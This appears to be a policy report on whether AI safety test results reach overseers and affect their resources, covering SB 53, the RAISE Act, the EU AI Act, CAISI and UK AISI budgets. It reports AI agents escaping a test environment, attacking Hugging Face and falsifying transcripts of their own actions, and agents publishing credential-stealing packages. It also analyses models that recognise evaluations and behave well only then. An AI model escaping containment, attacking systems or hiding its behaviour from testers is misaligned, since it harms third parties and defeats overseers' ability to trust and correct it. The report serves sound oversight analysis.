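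PART offers some evidence of how programs respond when a bad grade puts them at risk. Of the US programs that OMB first rated "results not demonstrated," 88 percent later scored better. Programs had good reason to try to improve, since the White House was far more likely to propose ending those rated "results not demonstrated" than those rated "adequate."

That improvement does not necessarily show that the programs worked better, because a program could escape the grade by acquiring the measures and data it had lacked. A job-training program that began to track its graduates' employment could earn a better grade without placing one more person in a job. The new data would still be useful, because managers could then see whether the training worked.

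Some programs probably improved, perhaps by following OMB's recommendations, although those that expected another low score had little reason to ask to be scored again. To separate improvement from better paperwork, OMB would have needed a measure that did not affect the grade and that the program did not produce. Accident precursors serve this purpose for nuclear plants. OMB had no such measure, so the 88 percent is much better evidence that programs responded to the grade than that the public got better services.

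### The price of a figure that matters

An operator, bank or ministry has little reason to distort a figure that nobody acts on. Once the figure triggers something costly, hiding a bad result may pay. Let C be the cost of setting off the trigger, F the extra penalty for getting caught hiding a bad result, and p the chance of getting caught. Someone who reports honestly pays C. Someone who hides the result pays C + F if caught and nothing otherwise. Hiding is therefore the cheaper choice, on average, when:

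p × (C + F) < C, or p < C / (C + F)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a trigger would cost an operator $10 million in inspections and repairs, and that an operator caught hiding a bad figure must pay this plus a $30 million penalty. Hiding the figure saves money on average if the chance of getting caught is below 25 percent. If the regulator makes the trigger harsher, so that it costs $30 million, hiding saves money at any chance below 50 percent. A regulator that strengthens a trigger therefore has to check the figures more often or punish false ones more heavily. If it checks less, it needs larger penalties or a milder trigger. This calculation covers only the financial incentive to hide a bad figure and doesn't predict what most operators do, since many would report honestly regardless and losing a license or a reputation may cost far more than a fine.

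Outright lying is probably a smaller problem than choices that can shift a figure across a threshold without anyone reporting something they know to be false. The owner of Arkansas Nuclear One argued openly for assumptions that favored it, as it was entitled to do. A bank can delay admitting that a loan has gone bad, and an agency can choose a target it knows it will meet.

Anyone setting a threshold, including one in an AI company's safety framework, also has to weigh false alarms against late warnings. A trigger set too high may go off only when little can be done, as the capital rule often did. The right balance depends largely on what action follows. When the NRC responds to a White finding with another inspection, a false alarm takes up some inspectors' time and may turn up something useful. Closing a bank by mistake is far more serious, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence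 first. A rule can therefore start with a low threshold if its first step is to gather more information.

No list of triggers will cover every danger, so regulators also need the authority to act when all the figures look good, and staff who can recognize when to use it. The bank regulators told GAO that prompt corrective action worked best when they had already used their other powers early and forcefully. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had two inspectors on site who could have pursued the leak at any time, but they had too little training to recognize the signs. The region was also short of staff because other plants had worse ratings.

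## What AI developers and testers report, and to whom

Almost no overseer of AI has to act on a bad safety result, whereas bank regulators must act when a bank's capital falls too low. AI overseers receive reports that developers write, or run tests that developers agree to, and then decide for themselves what to do. In December 2026 the main arrangements were state laws in the United States, a European Union law, and voluntary testing by CAISI and UK AISI, all of which concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

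### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. It must produce:

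- a public framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- a public transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played
- a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company
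- a confidential report of any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control.

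The confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Developers submit them through a portal linked from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. Cal OES must review the incident reports and may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot get the reports through a records request.

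Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. If a developer reports an incident in late January 2027 and Cal OES doesn't pass it on sooner, legislators will first read about it in January 2028, without the company's name. The first state budget they can write with that knowledge starts in July 2028. The delay is about as long as the one for GPRA figures.

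The law does not specify what Cal OES should do after it reviews a report. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to file a report, making a false statement, or not following the company's own framework. Truthfully reporting an alarming test result is not a violation. A bad result also does not bring Cal OES more staff or money. The law provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but that part takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

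This may be deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may prove bad, while a late one may come after the harm. That is a reasonable case for collecting reports before attaching consequences to them. But the evidence can improve later laws only if it reaches the people who write them, and much of what Cal OES receives will not reach them.

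### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act takes most of its reporting requirements from SB 53, including the framework, the transparency report and the quarterly summaries. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can share them with other government bodies and write rules that require more reporting. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

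The original act, signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly independent audit. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions. KPMG reports that Illinois has since passed a law requiring yearly outside audits. These audits check whether a developer complies with the law, not whether its models are safe.

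MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's law requires large developers to pay shares of the regulatory office's costs, a provision that California's law lacks. This gives the office income that doesn't depend on yearly appropriations. But the fee is not tied to test results, so a developer with an alarming result in New York would owe the same as before, whereas a nuclear plant with poor results gets more inspection and a larger bill.

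### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets special duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," roughly its term for frontier models. Developers must test these models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. For each model they put on the EU market, signatories send the AI Office a model report with their risk assessment, test results and safeguards. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the code calls for results for the model "fully elicited," meaning that the testers have tried hard to bring out everything it can do. The full reports are confidential, and companies publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

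The Commission has much stronger powers than the US state offices. Under the act it can demand documents, have its own experts evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't have to use any of these powers, so they are not a trigger rule.

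The code comes closest to connecting safety with resources, because it commits signatories to giving the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and computing power. However, it sets no amounts, and a worse test result doesn't automatically increase those resources.

### Voluntary testing by CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI receives access to models as well as documents. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes provide versions with weaker safeguards so that CAISI can look for national security risks.

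No law requires developers to take part, or requires anyone to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The developer and officials can still receive the results, but members of Congress can no longer look them up.

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer describes it as better connected to the rest of its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers publish some of its findings. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both listed vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and neither listed any from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have shared its findings in some other way.

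| Channel | What the overseer gets | What the public sees | What the overseer may do | Effect of a bad result on its resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Frameworks, transparency reports | Share incident reports; the attorney general can sue over violations | None |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Share reports, write further rules | None; developers' fees fund the office |
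| EU AI Act | Model reports, reports of serious incidents | Some summaries | Demand documents, evaluate, restrict, fine | None |
| CAISI | Access to models, its own test results | Little since June 2026 | Advise | None |
| UK AISI | Access to models, its own test results | Some findings | Advise | None |

### Whether federal law overrides the state laws

Federal law could still preempt, or override, the state laws. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. In December 2025 the President signed an executive order directing federal agencies to pursue a national approach to AI policy, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the White House urged Congress to pass a law that would. Cooley advised companies in March 2026 that both state laws would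 remain in force until Congress or a court acted.

Congress had not done so by the fall. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included preemption, but Transformer reports that the provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the bill with almost no chance of passing in that Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, still complained of "inaction by Congress" in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed in September.

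The federal government could also change the reporting without repealing anything. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, and developers can then follow it instead. New York's law has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state a copy of any federal incident report. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

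SecureWorld reported that in May 2026 the White House was considering making pre-release reviews mandatory. Transformer later described the White House as pursuing voluntary standards, in which CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role.

### Following one cyber test

Suppose a developer tests a new model by having it attack a simulated company network, and the model breaks in on 6 of 10 attempts. The result can stall at several points before it reaches anyone who sets a budget.

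SB 53 requires developers to summarize the assessments they carry out, but it doesn't require this particular test, so the result may never exist. As LawAI points out, a company can limit what Cal OES learns by studying its internal risks less thoroughly. The EU AI Act requires developers to test, so it leaves them less room to do this.

If the developer runs the test and releases the model, it must publish a summary of the results, but the summary need not include the figure "6 of 10." The developer could write instead that the model had improved at cyberattacks but remained below the company's threshold. It could also redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, as long as it described what it had removed and why. Some of these redactions are sensible, because a full account of how a model broke in could help an attacker.

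If the developer keeps the model for its own use, the result goes to Cal OES in a confidential summary and probably no further. The law lets Cal OES pass on incident reports, but LawAI finds no authority for it to share these summaries. The yearly report to the Legislature covers only incidents, not test results. So a legislator working on Cal OES's budget might learn that three incidents had occurred somewhere in the industry, but not that an unreleased model could now break into networks most of the time.

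The result might reach officials another way. CAISI or UK AISI can run its own tests and brief officials if the developer has given it access. If the developer puts the model on the EU market, the AI Office should get the figure in a model report. The EU AI Act also lets EU regulators share some information with their American counterparts, so US officials could conceivably learn a Californian company's result from the EU.

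### When a test became an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cyber evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to LawAI, about 1,200 copies of the models were running as agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The headline of Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, suggests that OpenAI did not have to report even this to California. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only in a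 way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." A developer can easily argue that this condition was not met.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, although it was unclear whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. The act also normally covers models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI thinks the more natural reason for the report was the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

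OpenAI did not report an earlier incident. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A year with one reported incident could therefore have had several. An overseer that counts reports to decide whether it needs more staff may conclude that there were few incidents, when in fact the rules did not require some of them to be reported.

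SB 53's definition of a frontier model may be leaving out more and more of the models that matter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If they also fall below that threshold under the law's way of counting, Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to publish transparency reports for those models or report incidents involving them. Developers can report voluntarily, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the Legislature can change it. LawAI recommends that the duty to report incidents cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

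### Company thresholds and who applies them

In AI, the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks are the closest equivalent to trigger rules. For each threshold, a company usually describes a dangerous capability in words and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two such levels for cyberattacks. A model reached "High" if, for example, it could automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reached "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and while still developing a Critical one. An internal group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decided, and a board committee oversaw the process.

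When a model breaks into a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, someone still has to judge whether it is "High." That means judging whether the network was reasonably well defended, and whether a model that succeeded without any human defenders present would also succeed against a real company. Under SB 53, the developer makes these judgments, writes the thresholds and runs most of the tests. It can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

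There are good reasons to leave some of this to developers, who know their models best and can change a poor test faster than a legislature can. SB 53 also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework or to make a materially false statement about it. But honest mistakes are exempt if they were reasonable, and the penalty is small compared with what a release may be worth. Suppose admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would cost $50 million in delay, and hiding it adds only a $1 million penalty if someone finds out. With the formula used earlier for trigger rules:

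chance of getting caught below which hiding pays = 50 / (50 + 1) = 98%

The numbers are hypothetical and leave out whistleblowers, employees' consciences, and damage to the company's reputation. These may well matter more than the fine. But the numbers do show that the fine can't do much to make a company comply with the law. The law's protections for employees who report dangers to the attorney general are probably more important.

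Vague thresholds are also a problem, because it is hard to show that a company has violated one. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a company that makes precise promises takes a greater legal risk than one that promises only to consider the evidence. Agencies under GPRA had a similar reason to choose easy targets.

### Whether the results can support a decision

Even if every result reached an overseer, comparing companies would be hard. Tests differ in difficulty, in the tools a model gets, in whether its safeguards are on, and in how many attempts it has. The number of attempts alone can reverse a ranking. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

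chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one company's model succeeds on 10 percent of attempts, and the company reports its single-attempt success rate. Another company's model succeeds on only 5 percent of attempts, but that company counts a task as solved if any of 20 attempts works.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 5% |
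| Attempts allowed | 1 | 20 |
| Reported success rate | 10% | 64% |

An overseer that looked only at the last line would send its inspectors to the wrong company. The second company's figure is valid, since a real attacker can also try many times, but it measures something different from the first company's.

CAISI and UK AISI can help with this because each can give several companies' models the same test under the same conditions. I think this is the best argument for government testing, and it is also why the end of CAISI's publications matters. The companies' own reports remain useful for following one developer over time, if that developer keeps its tests the same. Very large changes are also clear without precise measurement. If last year's model never broke into a network and this year's nearly always does, a dispute over the number of attempts won't change the conclusion.

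Developers also choose much of what they disclose. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but lets each company decide how to assess them, so the companies that look hardest for risks may appear the most dangerous. Harsher penalties for failing to report may not be enough to fix this, because a company can avoid finding problems. LawAI suggests that regulators could shield companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as happens in aviation. It also recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

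Many of the reported items are procedures, such as publishing a framework, reviewing it, or hiring an outside evaluator. In GPRA's terms, these are outputs. Overseers want fewer disasters, which is an outcome, but catastrophic accidents are so rare that a careless company and a careful one would probably both report zero for years. Tests of dangerous capabilities fall between outputs and outcomes. They measure what a model could do, which is a necessary part of the risk, but not how likely anyone is to let it happen.

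Results also go out of date quickly. A test covers one model with one set of tools, and a developer may replace the model within months. OpenAI released one of the models involved in the July attack while the incident was underway. A yearly summary for legislators will therefore mostly describe models that companies have already replaced. This matters less for deciding whether an office needs ten more engineers than for deciding whether to allow a particular release, because the office will still need engineers when the next model arrives.

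### Models that notice the test

An AI model, unlike a coolant pipe in a nuclear plant, may be able to tell when it is being inspected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

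Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. The danger is easiest to see in the worst case, where a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. Let b be the rate at which it would misbehave in normal use, and q the share of tests it recognizes. Then:

measured rate of misbehavior = (1 − q) × b

If b is 5 percent and q is 96 percent, testers will measure 0.2 percent, and the model will look 25 times safer than it is. If recognition has no effect on its behavior, they will measure the full 5 percent. An overseer who sees only the 0.2 percent cannot tell a safe model from one that recognized the tests. More tests of the same kind won't help, because they would all have the same bias.

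The problem mostly affects tests of whether a model chooses to do something harmful. A model that breaks into a difficult network has shown that it can, whether or not it treated the exercise as real. A model that fails might have held back, so high scores on capability tests are more reliable than low ones. Similarly, bad behavior in a test is stronger evidence than good behavior.

The records can be unreliable too. According to LawAI, some of OpenAI's agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions during the Hugging Face attack. Before relying on a test, an overseer therefore has to ask how the testers know what the model did.

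Like most GPRA reports, these results leave out what more money would achieve, whether it was spent on inspectors, better tests or stronger security at the developer.

### Proposals to give results more force

California may soon change some of this. In a September order, Newsom asked for recommendations on independent checks of developers' reports, a verified "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations in November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

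These recommendations were not law. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that Newsom planned an order to help agencies prepare. Newsom was about to leave office, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. No independent verifiers officially exist yet, as the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them.

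LawAI's proposed amendments would require more reporting and allow more sharing. Developers would have to report a model's escape from its controls whether or not it caused harm, and to tell Cal OES within 24 hours when a risk rose substantially above the level they last reported. Cal OES could compel records and testimony, and could share the regular risk reports with federal agencies and other states.

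Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

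Under this plan a bad result could restrict what a company does, and the company would no longer be the only one judging the result. But officials would have to decide whether to block training before the new model existed, using tests of its predecessor and a forecast of how much more capable it would be. If the forecasts are poor, officials will either stop many harmless projects or set the threshold so high that they rarely use the power. The waiting period would depend less on the forecast, and it would give evaluators time to test the stronger model before its help becomes hard to undo.

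David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that a regulated industry has shaped the rules to its own advantage, often by making them too expensive for new competitors. The charge has some merit. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion and 20 percent at one with $100 million. Lawmakers could exempt smaller firms, as SB 53 mostly does. They would still have to keep the leading labs from writing the tests or supplying most of the evaluators, which is hard in a field with so few experts.

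Anthropic's interest in the rules is a good reason to examine their details but a weak reason to reject the rules, since the plan would restrict Anthropic too. Letting developers set their own thresholds and interpret their own results also gives them a lot of influence over how safe they appear.

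## What overseers have done with AI safety results

Almost no rules specify what AI overseers must do with a bad safety result, so the only way to learn whether results matter is to look at what happened afterward. The table lists the main episodes up to December 5, 2026.

| When | Result or event | What followed | Was it the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2025 | CAISI found ways around Anthropic's safeguards | Anthropic fixed them | Yes |
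| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview could carry out large cyberattacks on its own | The White House set up a task force, and officials met bank executives | Very likely |
| May 2026 | The same | Three more developers agreed to let CAISI test their models | Perhaps in part |
| By summer 2026 | CAISI tested Mythos | The Commerce Department restricted it | Apparently not |
| Spring to November 2026 | Mythos, then reports of AI agents out of control | Lawmakers proposed more money for CAISI, but its allocation stayed at $10 million | – |
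| September 2026 | Reports of AI agents out of control | The President asked companies to join a voluntary safety pact | Very likely |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | Yes |
| December 2026 | Two OpenAI models broke into UK AISI's hardest test network | Too early to tell | – |

Some of these are incidents, or abilities that officials could have learned about from a developer or the news, rather than safety evaluations.

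### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a better-funded CAISI, describes a hasty federal response. Within days the White House had set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. But weeks after the release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

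Officials arranged the meeting with bank executives too quickly for it to have been part of an existing plan, which rules out one rival explanation. National security was surely a motive, but it isn't a rival explanation, because the model's abilities created the security problem. Press attention is harder to rule out. Officials may have acted because banks and journalists were alarmed, and IFP doesn't describe which test results, if any, the officials had read. So Mythos is good evidence that a frightening new ability can get senior officials' attention quickly, but weaker evidence that they use safety evaluations.

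The administration later went further, imposing export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but Transformer reports that the decision came out of a contest among people close to the President, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI's head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and Fall's office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. The tests seem to have had little influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

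Politics could also explain the restrictions, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had named the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to SecureWorld. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this explanation, since OpenAI was not involved in the dispute. But OpenAI's model was released after a delay, while Anthropic's faced export controls, and either politics or a difference between the models could explain that.

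If Transformer is right, the government had CAISI's results and mostly did not use them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a test result can influence what an official believes about a model without coming up in the debate over what to do. Transformer itself hedges on this point.

### New testing agreements in May

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had recently renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The timing suggests that Mythos was part of the reason for the agreements. A day earlier, The New York Times had reported that the White House was considering mandatory reviews because of Mythos. A company that expects mandatory testing has good reason to volunteer first, and may hope that volunteering will make a mandate unnecessary.

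CAISI might have signed up the other three big developers even without Mythos, because the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already given it the job of evaluating frontier models, and two of the five were already taking part. Fall gave a general explanation, that independent measurement is essential to understanding frontier AI and what it means for national security. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck, a security executive quoted by SecureWorld, thought companies also gained commercially, because taking part makes them look responsible and feeds demand for security products. The most likely explanation is probably that Mythos sped up something CAISI already wanted, but nobody involved has said so.

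The stronger measure was not adopted. In June the President signed an executive order that favored voluntary cybersecurity assessments, according to Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on an investment website. Miller also reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, citing national security. In May the Commerce Department had removed the section describing the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

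The agreements gave CAISI more models to test but no money, which has to come from Congress or elsewhere in the government.

### CAISI's budget

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research. Of this, "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to the explanatory statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. That amount is a maximum, so NIST could have spent less.

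CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. That brought its budget to about $15 million a year. The loan was made before June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed the center CAISI and turned it more toward national security. The money was for building tools to test models, so the loan can't have been a response to the later results of those tests.

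The President asked for much more for fiscal year 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, published in April 2026, requested an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. (NIST's June slides, *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), give the total as $28 million, probably because they count an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI program as CAISI's.) About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and publishing evaluations. NIST would add 34 positions, including two senior specialists in cyber offense.

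This request was probably not a response to Mythos. The two appeared at about the same time, but IFP points out that the administration had prepared the request before the model's release. NIST's justification cites "rapidly expanding demands" on CAISI and the AI Action Plan, and it lists what CAISI would test with the money, but it cites no finding from any CAISI test.

The rest of the budget supports this reading. The President proposed cutting NIST's funding by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and AI was the only program that would get more money. Quantum science would lose $30 million and biotechnology $20 million. The administration had made AI a priority in 2025, so it would probably have protected CAISI whatever the test results. Earlier tests may still have created some of the demand NIST describes, since agencies that found CAISI's first evaluations useful would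 ask for more.

Congress had not settled CAISI's funding by late 2026. The House bill provided $725 million for NIST's research programs, $119 million less than the year before, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for all of NIST and mentions AI but not CAISI. Neither total shows what CAISI would receive, because a committee can raise one office's funding while cutting the agency's total.

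ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, CAISI was still on an allocation of $10 million a year. Fall had resigned as its leader after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. (CAISI had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but this report keeps the older name to avoid confusion.) Two former officials said the White House had asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury CAISI's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the President would bring it more money.

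### Proposals for more money

Several people proposed larger budgets for CAISI in 2026. Some of the amounts below are authorizations, in which Congress permits a program and caps its funding. The program receives the money only if Congress also appropriates it.

| Amount a year | Who proposed it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | House Science Committee's bill | Cybersecurity, American leadership in AI |
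| $27 million | The President | Growing demand for tests |
| $84 million | IFP | The cost of everything the AI Action Plan asks of CAISI, made urgent by Mythos and GPT-5.5 |
| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte | CAISI's many responsibilities |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize the $20 million and give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on June 25 (*Full Committee Markup*). The amount is less than the President had requested two months earlier.

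Obernolte, a California Republican and the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he did so because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, again because the right number was unclear. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill from earlier that month, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section on CAISI that would also have authorized $100 million, according to Transformer.

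Transformer attributes the smaller figure to a more mundane cause, a House rule that keeps bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling was $20 million. That would explain why the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher amount but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill." If so, the Science Committee chose $20 million because it was the most the bill could authorize, and the choice shows little about how seriously its members took the danger.

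The lawmakers' stated reasons were broad. Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, connected the bill to the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, competition with China and the AI Action Plan. Obernolte talked about workload. An outside observer, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, came closest to citing a test result. He told Transformer that awareness of cybersecurity risks and what the publication called the "chaotic response to Mythos" had spurred interest in reform. That seems plausible, since the $100 million proposals came within a few months of Mythos. But lobbying is another possible explanation. By August OpenAI was also asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and a developer may prefer voluntary testing by a well-funded CAISI to a regulator with the power to block its models.

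Obernolte did not know what more money would buy, which had also been the problem in GPRA's pilots. IFP had made a rough attempt to work this out by listing CAISI's tasks, estimating the staff and computing power each would need, and comparing the totals with similar organizations. It concluded that CAISI could run basic evaluations for a few critical risks with $26 million, and that $84 million would let it test more models, more often and for more dangers, and work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI. IFP wants the larger budget, and its costs are estimates, but a legislator can at least see what the additional $58 million is for.

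### A performance measure for AI testing

NIST included a performance measure in its budget request, the number of "published rapid testing and evaluation reports of frontier AI models." NIST gave targets for this number at two levels of funding.

| Reports published | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

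This is part of the case for extra money, but that does not make it a goal in the Commerce Department's GPRA plan. It improves on most GPRA measures by showing how the result would change with the budget. In 2027, $16 million would buy four more reports, or about $4 million each. That overstates the cost of a report, because the money would also pay for tests CAISI never publishes and research that helps in later years.

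The measure counts an output and does not show whether the reports were good or whether anybody changed a decision because of them. CAISI could meet the target with eight reports on models that nobody worries about.

The measure's larger problem is that it counts only published assessments. Two months after NIST sent Congress these targets, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Unless that changes, CAISI will report zero in 2027 however many models it tests, and the figure will be useless for deciding whether it needs more staff. A count of completed tests would work better and would reveal no secrets.

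Congress took some interest in the results. In August, ABC News reports, it began asking why the publications had stopped. Members who planned to ignore the results would have had little reason to ask, so this is modest evidence that some wanted to use them. However, the House Science Committee staff's background paper for a July hearing on the research budget, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), gave CAISI's requested funding and positions but left out the targets for reports. It mostly repeated the administration's reasons for the increase.

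### UK AISI's budget

UK AISI is much larger. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News describes CAISI's budget as about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts CAISI's loan:

6 × $15 million = $90 million

8 × $10 million = $80 million

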